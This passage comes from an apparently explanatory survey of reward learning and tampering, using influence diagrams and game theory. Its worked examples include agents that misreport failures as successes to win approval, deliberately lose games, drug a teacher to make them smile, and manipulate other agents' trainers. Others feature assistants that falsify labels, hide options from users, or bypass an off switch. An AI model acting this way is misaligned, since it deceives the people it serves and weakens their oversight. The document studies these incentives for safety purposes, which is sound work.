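An unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the second row of the parents table shows, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct a second process with the same average reward function after every history, and a prior under which this second process is uninfluenceable. The new prior makes the same predictions about observations as the original, but may cover a larger set of environments. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Because the averages match, both processes have the same optimal behavior.

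The larger set may have to include impossible environments. In one variant, the parents write down their answers before the child chooses a parent, and the child then sees both. The construction adds twelve environments to the original four, and in each of the twelve, the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. These impossible effects cancel out across the sixteen environments, so the predictions remain correct.

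Armstrong's later post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) gives a more intuitive equivalent, in which a ghost with a firm opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer with the same probability as when the parents answer independently, but both answers now have a single cause, the ghost's opinion.

The difference matters when the child gets more information. If the child reads in the mother's diary that she favors banking, she becomes more likely than the father to answer "banker", and the process becomes riggable. The ghost's diary would change both probabilities equally, so the process would stay unriggable. An influenceable process is therefore unriggable only by coincidence, and further evidence will usually make it riggable.

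Even while the coincidence lasts, the agent can choose whom to ask based on convenience. In the grid experiment with four equally likely combinations, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and it expects a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, the agent's true expected reward is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that always asks her.

### Swapping the answers

An unriggable process can also let an agent reverse what it learns. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns its reward if its side wins. Before the coin falls, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its side loses. White's victory is the goal with probability ½ whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much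 easier than winning.

The partial converse does not prevent this. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with probability ½, and white ought to win in one and black in the other. In both worlds, the swap action changes how the coin lands, but the goal stays fixed. All the observations have the same probabilities as before, and the process is now uninfluenceable, yet the agent still swaps and deliberately loses the game. A designer who relies on uninfluenceability should therefore check that the environments in the proof represent the causes correctly, since matching probabilities are not enough.

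In a less artificial case from Shah, a student manipulates a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, while keeping the overall mix of deadlines the same. The average deadline doesn't reveal the manipulation, because the student benefits from how deadlines are matched to projects.

### Comparing the test with the diagrams

*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates between this framework and the influence diagrams. It splits each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and feedback, which helps determine the reward function. The process ρ corresponds to the rule that turns feedback into a reward function. Θ* becomes part of the environment because it is another fact hidden from the agent. In an uninfluenceable process, the environment and η together play the same role as the environment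 and Θ* in the direct learning diagram.

In a reply to the post, Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceability means the feedback has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggability means it has no effect on average. In the parents example, if the parents disagree, asking the other parent changes the child's career. The opposite disagreement is equally likely and changes it the other way, so the effects cancel on average. Carey's first condition has to refer to the reward function that the environment fixes. The agent's beliefs may still change, since a Bayesian agent that asks the expert ends up more certain than one that doesn't.

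Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to a feedback tampering incentive, but a process can have a tampering path in its diagram and still be unriggable. An analyst can find the path without any numbers, but needs the learning rule and the prior to test for riggability. The chess example gives a reason not to dismiss a tampering path when the process is unriggable, because the agent profits from its influence even though the average is unchanged.

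### Harm that passes the test

Both properties constrain what the agent learns, but they don't stop it from doing harm in other ways. Koen Holtman, in a comment on Armstrong's introduction, imagines an agent whose fixed reward function counts its teacher's smiles. The agent can't change this function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. In a diagram, the harmful path runs from the action through the teacher's smiles to the reward, without passing through the learned reward function.

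Uninfluenceable learning still allows the coercion that Everitt and colleagues warn about, in which an agent speeds up its learning by harmful means. Suppose a coin that has already landed determines the reward function. If the agent looks, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50/50. The expected belief is ½ in both cases, and only the spread of possible final beliefs differs. The calculation is the same if the agent forcibly interrogates an unwilling user instead of looking at a coin, so the interrogation is also compatible with uninfluenceable learning.

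## Modeling the human as a second decision maker

The tests for riggable and uninfluenceable learning treat the person who gives the feedback as part of the environment. The likelihood sets the probability of each answer, and these probabilities stay fixed whatever the machine does with the answers. Real people, however, adapt to the machine's behavior. A user who finds that an assistant treats "maybe" as yes may stop saying "maybe", and a user who has caught it exaggerating may discount its next report. To represent this, the analyst changes the feedback from a chance node to a decision node and gives the human a utility.

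Some ratings don't need a decision node. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. By that definition, a thumbs-up is a decision if the user would rate differently after learning that ratings retrain the model. If the user would click the same button regardless, a chance node is enough. Kenton and colleagues observe that people are almost fully agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others, so the same person may need a decision node in one diagram and a chance node in another.

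### Policies, equilibria and strategic relevance

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) introduced diagrams in which each decision or utility node belongs to one of two or more agents, while chance nodes belong to none. An information link still shows what is known at a decision, but it now also shows which agent knows it. If the human observes Θ* and the machine doesn't, Θ* has information links only to the human's decisions.

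The owner of each decision chooses a *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each option for every combination of values of the decision's parents. An agent's policy consists of all its decision rules, and a *policy profile* π contains one policy for each agent. Once the profile is fixed, every node has a probability distribution, and the analyst can calculate what each agent *i* expects from the utility nodes it owns:

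EUⁱ(π) = Σ E_π[U], summed over the utilities U of agent *i*.

With one agent, the analyst looks for the policy that maximizes this sum, but with two, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

Koller and Milch call a decision D′ *strategically relevant* to D if the owner of D has to take the decision rule at D′ into account to find the best rule at D. An analyst can check from the graph alone whether this is possible, using a test that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) restate in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. The analyst adds an extra parent to D′ to stand for its decision rule, and treats D and all its parents as known. D′ can be relevant to D if the added node has an unblocked path to a utility that belongs to D's owner and lies downstream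 of D.

### A signaling game with a shared utility

Kenton and colleagues draw CIRL, where only the human knows Θ*, as a game in which each player makes two decisions. The robot observes the human's decisions, and all four decisions affect a single utility node that both players share. The human chooses the policy P(Hᵢ | Θ*, Sᵢ), which was a fixed distribution in the 2019 diagram by Everitt and colleagues.

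A constructed example in which the human and the machine each make one decision shows what this changes. The human is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds and sends the message "rock" or "diamond". The machine reads the message and collects one item. Both players get 1 if the human wants that item and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Kind and owner | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Θ* | chance | none |
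| H | decision, human | Θ* (information link) |
| A | decision, machine | H (information link) |
| U | utility, both | Θ*, A |

The human can name the item they want (a literal code), name the other item (an inverted code), or say the same thing regardless of which item they want.

| Human's message | Machine's response | Expected utility for both | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Collects the item named | 1 | yes |
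| Inverted | Collects the other item | 1 | yes |
| Literal | Collects the other item | 0 | no |
| Inverted | Collects the item named | 0 | no |
| Always "rock" | Ignores the message | 0.5 | yes |

The probability that a human who wants rocks says "rock" is 1 under the literal code and 0 under the inverted one. Under the uninformative policy, it is the same as for a human who wants diamonds. These probabilities are the likelihood that a direct learning agent needs for Bayes' rule. They are part of the equilibrium here, whereas earlier the designer had to supply them. Whether the machine interprets "rock" correctly therefore depends on the code the human uses. A machine that gives the literal and inverted codes equal probability learns nothing from the message and expects 0.5.

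For spoken words, the literal code has a large advantage because both sides learned the language before the game began, not because the payoffs favor it. Many signals that machines learn from, such as how long a person hesitates or how hard they push back on a robot arm, have no agreed meaning, so a designer who assumes a code for them may assume the wrong one.

The uninformative equilibrium is worse for both players, but neither can improve on it by changing strategy alone. If the human starts naming the right item, the machine still ignores the message, and if the machine starts using the message, it finds no information there. Something similar could happen between users who click ratings at random because they think nobody uses them and a developer who ignores the ratings because they look random. Partly reliable codes are not stable in this game, because if the message were even slightly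 informative, the machine would do best to follow it, and the human would then do best to send the right message every time.

The relevance test shows why the two policies have to be solved together. The machine's rule is relevant to the human because it affects U through A, and nothing the human knows blocks that path. The human's rule is relevant to the machine through the collider H. The added node and Θ* both point into H, and because the machine observes H, the path from the added node through Θ* to U is open. If the machine could also observe Θ*, this path would close, and the machine would collect the right item whatever code the human used.

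Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot erred because it modeled the person as working alone. Treating the person's move as a deliberate signal fixed the error. In this diagram's terms, the robot had assumed a human policy that was not the best reply to the robot's policy.

### Reward modeling with separate utilities

In reward modeling, the machine's utility depends on the feedback and the human's depends on what the human wants, so the two players no longer share a utility node. Starting from the state drawing, the analyst replaces each feedback node Dᵢ with a human decision Hᵢ. It has information links from Θ* and from whatever the human can see of the state. The machine owns the rewards Rᵢ, which depend on the state and the feedback so far. The human owns new utilities Vᵢ, which depend on the state and Θ*. The shortest tampering path becomes

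A₁ → S₂ → H₂ → R₂.

People who rate a model may care about what it will do after training, which gives them a reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who each try to steer the trained policy toward their own preferences. It shows that with existing algorithms a labeler can gain by misreporting, and that a single strategic labeler can push the result arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. Any algorithm that leaves labelers no reason to misreport will, in the worst case, produce a policy *k* times worse than the best one, where *k* is the number of labelers. In a diagram where feedback is a chance node, such misreports would look like noise, and the analyst would have no reason to expect them to change when the training method does.

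In a second constructed example, the machine can misreport its results. An agent attempts a task that succeeds with probability 0.6. It sees the result, X, and sends the user a report, M, of "success" or "failure". The user sees only the report and makes a decision, H, to approve or reject. Approving a success is worth 1 to the user, approving a failure is worth −2, and rejecting is worth 0. The agent gets 1 for every approval. The agent's reward R therefore depends only on H, while the user's utility V depends on both X and H.

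| Agent's reports | User's response | Agent expects | User expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" | Trusts the report and approves | 1 | −0.2 |
| Always "success" | Knows this and rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Approves reported successes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Success" for all successes and 75% of failures, by prior commitment | Knows this and approves reported successes | 0.9 | 0 |

The trusting user gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. An analyst who modeled this user as a chance node that always approves a reported success would conclude that lying raises the agent's reward from 0.6 to 1. That is correct while the user keeps trusting the agent, but once the user knows the agent's policy, the same lies bring the agent no reward.

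Honest reporting is better for both players than the second row, but it is not an equilibrium, because the agent can gain 0.4 by calling every failure a success while the user relies on its reports. Every equilibrium of this game leaves both players with 0. The user is willing to approve only if the probability *p* of success, given the report, satisfies *p* − 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which means *p* ≥ ⅔. Whatever the result, the agent sends the report most likely to win approval, so all the reports it sends must be equally likely to win it. If that likelihood were above zero, the probability of success would have to be at least ⅔ after every report it sends. This is impossible, because the average over reports is 0.6.

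The last row assumes that the agent can commit to a policy before the user chooses one. Let *x* be the share of failures it reports as successes. Approving reported successes gives the user an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.8*x*, which is at least zero when *x* is at most 0.75. At *x* = 0.75, the agent earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if the user approves, but the user is indifferent between approving and rejecting. At *x* = 0.74, the user strictly prefers to approve, for an expected payoff of 0.008, and the agent still earns 0.896. Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion.

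A released model may have this power of commitment without anyone intending it. Its weights stay fixed while users learn its track record, so users are responding to a policy that can't adjust to them. If developers keep the versions that earn the most approval from experienced users, they may select for a model that reports every success correctly and hides most of its failures. Even users who know its track record perfectly would keep approving, though they would be no better off than without the model.

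### Why a path through the human still counts as control

In the reporting game, the agent's path to reward is M → H → R. Like the information path A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ in direct learning, it passes through a decision, but the rule about control exempts only paths through the agent's own later actions, which the agent chooses to increase the same rewards. The user chooses H to increase V, so a report that leaves the user worse informed can still raise R, as in the first and last rows of the table.

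When the human shares the machine's utility, misleading them will often work against the machine's own objective. The path still counts as control, partly because the human's actions may have physical effects that raise the machine's utility, and partly because steering a human who sees only part of what happens, or chooses imperfectly, may help the machine more than informing them. Determining whether the machine gains by steering requires calculating the equilibrium. The theorem about instrumental control incentives does not settle this because it applies to a single agent with a single decision, and Kenton and colleagues note that systems with several agents need their own incentive concept.

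When there is more than one machine, one can change another's behavior by manipulating the person who trains it. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli point out that agents may have incentives to manipulate one another's reward functions to change one another's policies. For example, a delivery robot might mislead the person who trains a cleaning robot, so that the cleaning robot learns to stay out of its way. A diagram of the delivery robot alone would miss this path, because the feedback it corrupts is the cleaning robot's, not its own. Commenting on Ward's forum post of the same title (2022), Rohin Shah objected that the proposed remedy is temporary at best, because it works while the manipulating agent is uncertain about the reward, but the manipulation starts once the agent has learned as much as it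 can.

### Changing a policy before or after people adapt

The agent sends identical reports in the first two rows of the reporting game, but the rows differ in whether the user knows about those reports when choosing a policy. Hammond and colleagues represent this difference in *causal games*, which are multi-agent influence diagrams whose arrows represent cause and effect under every policy profile. They add one node for each decision rule and one for the probability distribution of every other variable. Arrows among the added nodes show which rules an agent would revise if another rule or distribution changed. These arrows may form loops, since each player's best rule can depend on the other's.

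A *post-policy* intervention changes a variable after all agents have chosen their policies, so none of them adapt. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a decision rule or a distribution before the other agents choose their policies, and they know about the change when they choose. Suppose a developer replaces an honest agent with one that always reports success. If the change is post-policy, the user keeps approving and loses 0.2 on average. If it is pre-policy, the user stops approving and both get 0.

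Hammond and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a job market. An applicant is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the only information available to the firm's hiring system is whether the applicant went to university. A job raises the applicant's payoff by 5, while university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university, the firm hires only graduates, and the applicant's expected payoff is 3.5. If a lottery instead sends a random half of applicants to university, the result depends on whether the firm knows about it. If the firm knows, it learns nothing from a degree and does best to hire everyone, so the applicant's expected payoff is 4.25. If the firm doesn't know and keeps rejecting non-graduates,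 the applicant's expected payoff is 1.75.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that, for systems that learn by repetition, a pre-policy change holds in every episode, so the learner can adjust to it, while a post-policy change affects a single episode after learning has settled. A short trial with raters who have never encountered a deceptive model is closer to a post-policy change. It may measure how much a model gains from people who still trust it, but not much about what it would gain from people who have used it for a year.

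The added nodes can also reveal an influence on people that the ordinary diagram leaves out. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, a design meant to remove the incentive to shift those opinions. The ordinary diagram has no path from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks. But if the developers fitted the predictor to past behavior, then the way users change in response to recommendations has shaped its predictions and, through them, the system's policy. The system therefore adapts to how people can be influenced. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can rely on the ordinary diagram only if nothing else in the system shapes the distributions of its chance and utility nodes. A reward model fitted to people who have been reacting to the agent raises the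 same concern.

Causal games also help rule out empty threats. A *subgame* is a part of the game that the players can solve without knowing what happens in the rest, and a *subgame perfect* equilibrium is one in which the policies are also in equilibrium within every subgame that play could reach. Hammond and colleagues describe two warehouse robots. The first can move fast, which sometimes breaks things, or slowly, which never does. The second sees this choice and decides whether to patrol, which repairs any damage but may obstruct the first. In one Nash equilibrium, the first moves fast and the second patrols whatever the first does. But if the first had moved slowly, the second would earn 5 by patrolling and 6 by staying put. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because the second robot would have no reason to patrol in that case.

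People who supervise machines make this sort of threat when they promise to throw away good work as punishment. Suppose the user in the reporting game could see the result directly, which adds a link from the result X to the user's decision H, but announced that they would reject even a success if the report was too short. Rejecting a success lowers the user's payoff by 1, so an agent that reasons by subgame perfection would disregard the announcement. More usefully, the added link makes the agent's reporting rule irrelevant to the user's decision, because knowing X closes the path through the collider M. The user approves successes and rejects failures whatever the report says, both players have an expected payoff of 0.6, and the agent gains nothing by lying. In the original game, the user can't see X, each side's best rule depends on the other's, and there is no smaller subgame to solve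 first.

### What the players must agree on

Adding a second decision maker makes the analysis depend on which equilibrium the players reach. The job market example has equilibria in which the applicant's expected utility is 5, 4 or 3.5. Hammond and colleagues answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, or ask whether something holds in every equilibrium or only in some. Such answers are more accurate than a single number but often less useful. A designer who learns that a feedback scheme yields either 1 or 0.5 still needs a reason to expect the better outcome. Subgame perfection doesn't provide a reason in the signaling game, because the game has no smaller subgames and so no equilibria are ruled out.

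An equilibrium may also fail to exist when agents randomize separately at each decision, as they usually do in influence diagrams. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for finite games if agents may randomize over complete policies, which lets an agent coordinate its choices at different decisions. Hammond and colleagues show that, with separate randomization, an equilibrium exists if the agents remember everything they knew and did, and that a weaker condition, *sufficient recall*, is also enough. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance arrows among its own decision rules contain no loop.

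The calculations also assume that the players agree about the game itself. In the standard treatment, which Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) review in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, each player has a private *type*, and everyone's beliefs start from a single probability distribution over types, the *common prior*. In CIRL, the human's type is Θ*. Hammond and colleagues make the same assumption in their causal games, where all agents know the true distributions of the chance and utility nodes. They say that one could relax it, but that doing so would introduce complications, which they leave aside.

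In the reporting game, a wrong prior does as much damage as misplaced trust in the agent's reports. Suppose the user believes that the task succeeds 80% of the time. They know that the agent always reports success, so they rightly learn nothing from its reports. But since 0.8 is above the threshold of ⅔, they approve everything, expecting an average of 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Their true average is −0.2, the same as for a user who believes every report, and the agent gets its full reward of 1. An agent that could influence users' beliefs about its general success rate would thus have a second way to tamper, without making a false report about any particular task.

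Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, who model deception with multi-agent influence diagrams, point to hypergame theory for representing players who are unsure which game they are in. It suits feedback well, since many users don't know that their reactions are used for training. But the analyst must then specify what each player thinks the game is, which adds to the already demanding work of specifying the model. Vonk and colleagues note that every game model requires someone to find out the players' utilities, in more detail if the game has private types. They find that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited despite the theoretical advances.

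### One agent or two

The two-player diagram assumes that the human and the machine are separate agents. Kenton and colleagues tried to derive facts of this kind from experiments. They change how variables respond to one another, record which decision rules adapt, and use the results to identify the decision and utility nodes. They then assign connected decisions and utilities to the same agent. For CIRL, this procedure finds the right dependencies but assigns every decision to one agent, because all the decisions connect to the single shared utility. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, which they attribute to CIRL breaking one of the procedure's assumptions.

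In the CIRL diagram, the machine can steer the human along A₁ → S₂ → H₂ → S₃ → R₃, as with the diamond left in the doorway. Mistakenly assigning H₂ to the same agent as A₁ would make this a path through the agent's own later action. An analyst looking for tampering would then read it as an incentive to inform the human and miss the incentive to control, even though the system had not changed.

Merging the human and the machine into one agent also changes the result of the signaling game. A single agent choosing both the message and the item would pick the best combination and earn 1, so the uninformative equilibrium would disappear. But that agent would know Θ* when choosing the message and have forgotten it when choosing the item. Its two decision rules are relevant to each other, so it lacks sufficient recall, while the human and the machine, with one decision each, both have it. Kenton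 and colleagues suggest that a condition involving sufficient recall might let a future procedure tell apart agents that share a utility, and in this game it would.

Drawing a system's components as separate agents is sometimes misleading. In *actor-critic* learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. When each is analyzed separately, neither component has an incentive under the single-agent criterion to influence the state of the world. Yet the system as a whole learns to influence it to get reward. Kenton and colleagues proposed that a coarser diagram, with one agent that maximizes reward, is also accurate.

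Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved this for a one-step example. They count a group as one agent if modeling it as one correctly predicts its behavior, including after interventions. To check this, they translate each intervention on the detailed model into one on the simpler model and compare the resulting distributions. Whether a group qualifies can depend on the kind of rationality assumed. In some cases, a group does not qualify when each member plays a best response to the others, but does under another notion of rational choice.

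The actor-critic result is relevant to reward modeling, where one component predicts people's judgments and another maximizes the prediction. By analogy, the two components together can behave like an agent that seeks approval even if neither aims at it alone. An analyst who gives them separate utilities and finds no incentive to influence the human should therefore redraw the pair as one agent and check for that incentive again.

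A similar doubt applies to the human, because diagrams tend to show one human where a developer has hundreds of raters. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens of five countries who voted on how much to pollute, and tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the effect of changing the citizens' preferences. Compared with a forecast of no change, the model cut the error by 95% under a voting rule that charges people for the effect of their vote on others, and by 89% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9% larger than the no-change forecast's. How well a single human node summarizes many raters may likewise depend on how the developer combines their ratings.

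## Humans who see only part of what happens or choose imperfectly

No human rater sees everything an agent does. The user of a web search assistant reads a summary, not the pages behind it, and someone checking a software installation may read only the log. An influence diagram can represent this by adding a chance node Oᵢ at each step for what the human observes. An arrow runs from the state to Oᵢ, and an information link runs from Oᵢ to the human's decision Hᵢ. If the agent can change what the human observes without changing anything else, another arrow runs from the agent's last action to Oᵢ.

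In reward modeling, the agent can then gain along the path

A₁ → O₂ → H₂ → R₂.

The agent's action changes what the human sees, which changes the feedback. If the human acts in the world instead of rating, as in CIRL, the path continues through the human's next action to later states:

A₁ → O₂ → H₂ → S₃ → R₃.

Researchers proved the main results about humans who see only part of what happens or choose imperfectly in game models defined by equations for the states, observations and rewards. Diagrams with observation nodes conveniently display these games, but the proofs don't rely on the diagrams.

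### Interference by a machine that shares the human's goal

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the human would ever interfere with the human's observations. A *partially observable assistance game* is a version of CIRL in which the human and the assistant each have their own observations, which may leave out part of the state. A solution is an *optimal policy pair*, a human policy and an assistant policy that together earn the highest expected reward.

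An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant has another action that has the same effects on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative observation. The two actions differ only in their effect on the observation, which is the arrow from A to O. One observation is strictly more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second. An assistant isn't interfering if it blocks the human's view because the job requires it.

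Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Interference leaves that human less certain but doesn't make their beliefs systematically wrong.

If the human's observations determine everything the assistant observes, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering action. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a computer that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The human then either runs an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or skips it for 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human skips it. The assistant's best policy is to turn logging on first, which reveals its failures to the human. The human then runs the experiment only after a success,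 and the expected reward rises to 0.5.

### Hiding options to pass on private information

The result changes when the assistant knows something that the human doesn't and has no way to tell them. Suppose the human asks for a list of the ten versions of CUDA, only some of which are available. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software, and it can remove any versions from the list before the human sees it. The human then picks a version, and both receive a payoff of 1 if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

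The assistant's best policy is to hide every incompatible version. If two of five available versions are compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. Any choice from the filtered list succeeds, even if the human doesn't know about the filter. However, all but one of the assistant's 1,024 ways to edit the list are interfering actions, and every optimal policy pair uses some of them.

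This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never makes a single decision maker worse off. The two are consistent because a human learns more from a list if they know how the assistant produced it. A human who sees a shortened list without knowing why versions are missing learns less than they would from the full list, but one who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns which versions are both available and compatible.

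Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could switch to a policy that has the same effects on states and rewards but gives strictly more information to a human who knows the policy. Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere in this sense. Roughly, the proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one and has the human ignore the extra information, so the pair gets as much reward as before.

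This definition also covers physical acts. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, it could show this by trying the handle in front of the human. If trying the handle would have no other effect, not trying it counts as interference.

### When a message is not enough

The assistant no longer needs to filter the list if it can send the human everything it has observed. Emmons and colleagues prove that in that case some optimal pair contains no interfering actions, but they point out that real messages take time to read and that the human may not understand them.

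Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a request for oversight can fail even when the two sides share a reward. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors detect that a bracket will give way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grasp is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking would reduce the reward by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking and topples the stack.

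If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator can infer from a request that they should stop the robot. Without that understanding, the operator intervenes only if they already thought the probability of a hazard was above about 34%. Tong finds that repeated rounds can help because the operator learns from accidents and earlier requests, though the first accident may cause serious harm.

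Private information can also make it best for a machine not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
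|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code immediately and waits only with the newer code, the average payoff is 7/4. A perfectly rational human who shares the assistant's goal therefore does better when the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

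If the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, the assistant can always defer to the human and still play optimally. In intermediate cases, information has no consistent effect on how often the assistant defers. Garber and colleagues construct games where giving the human better information, or allowing a limited message, makes the optimal assistant defer less often.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

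An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the human chooses between two servers, and the assistant later chooses one for the human. A server suits either graphics processing (GPU) or general computing (CPU), and CPU servers have either Intel or AMD chips. The human's choice is worth up to 1, but the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it matches the human's preference between GPU and CPU.

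When both servers on offer are CPU servers, a human who maximizes immediate reward picks the one with the preferred chip, so the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters more. The assistant can learn that preference by making one server look like a GPU server. The totals below apply the paper's payoffs to this case and assume each preference is equally likely to go either way.

| What the assistant shows | What the human does | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
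|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true specifications | Picks the preferred chip | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A false GPU label on one server | Picks the kind of server they prefer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The true specifications | Uses the choice as a code for "GPU" or "CPU" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The true specifications | Picks the preferred chip and sends a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false label interferes at the level of both the whole policy and the single action. An optimal pair without interference exists, in the third row, but it requires the human to give up the better chip to send a coded signal, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. The incentive goes away if the human plays that way or, more realistically, if the human and assistant can exchange messages. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the human has the missing information. The assistant could ask for it,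 but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a related technique that works through the state. The robot predicts how a person would act under each goal they might have, then steers them toward a state where their next move will reveal the goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker uses what it learns to catch the hider sooner. The seeker's influence follows the path A₁ → S₂ → H₂ → A₂. The false GPU label changes only what the human sees, so its influence follows A₁ → O₂ → H₂ → A₂. Both paths give the machine information for its next action, but the hider does not benefit from it.

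### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

When people choose imperfectly, the assistant has an incentive to interfere even if neither side has private information. Under the Boltzmann model, people are more likely to pick the better option when its advantage is larger. Emmons and colleagues apply this model to a human who must run a command with one of two settings. One setting is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that indicates only which setting is better.

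With the summary, the human expects the better setting to be worth 4 more than the other. At β = 1, they pick the wrong one less than 2% of the time. With the manual page, the human learns in half of all cases that the difference is only 1, and then picks wrongly 27% of the time. The table also shows results for two other values of β, calculated with the same formula.

| Reliability of choice (β) | Expected reward with the manual | Expected reward with the summary |
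|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

At β = 0.1 the incentive reverses, because a human who chooses almost at random benefits from knowing when a lot is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that giving the human full information is at least as good as withholding some for sufficiently small β. For sufficiently large β, withholding helps if the extra detail reveals only how much better the best option is, but the advantage shrinks toward zero as the human's choices approach perfection.

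This incentive is the least convincing of the three as a guide to design. The rationale for it is that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. The result depends entirely on people being careless when little is at stake, and a different model of error could reverse it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a different model, in which people's mistakes come from biased beliefs. Its assistant earns the reward from the task minus a penalty for intervening. Calculating exactly what the person believes is intractable, partly because it requires simulating their thinking.

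### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products has a drawback. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide any product from the human, who chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule. The assistant does best by hiding the products it expects to be worst on the quality the human can't see.

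The trade-off is clear without a simulation in the limiting case where the assistant sees its quality for all five products and the human always picks the best visible one.

| Products hidden | Average of the quality the assistant sees | Average of the quality the human sees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
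| 4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

An assistant that hides four products makes the choice for the human and uses none of the human's knowledge. In 30,000 simulated games per setting, Emmons and colleagues found that this was still best when the human chose almost at random, even though the assistant saw quality for only two products. Hiding a moderate number of products worked better when the human was more reliable. An assistant with no private observations lost reward with every product it hid, and the incentive to hide products grew as the assistant observed more. Because the human was simulated, the experiment shows what follows from the Boltzmann rule but provides little evidence about how real customers respond to a filtered list.

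### When the agent maximizes approval

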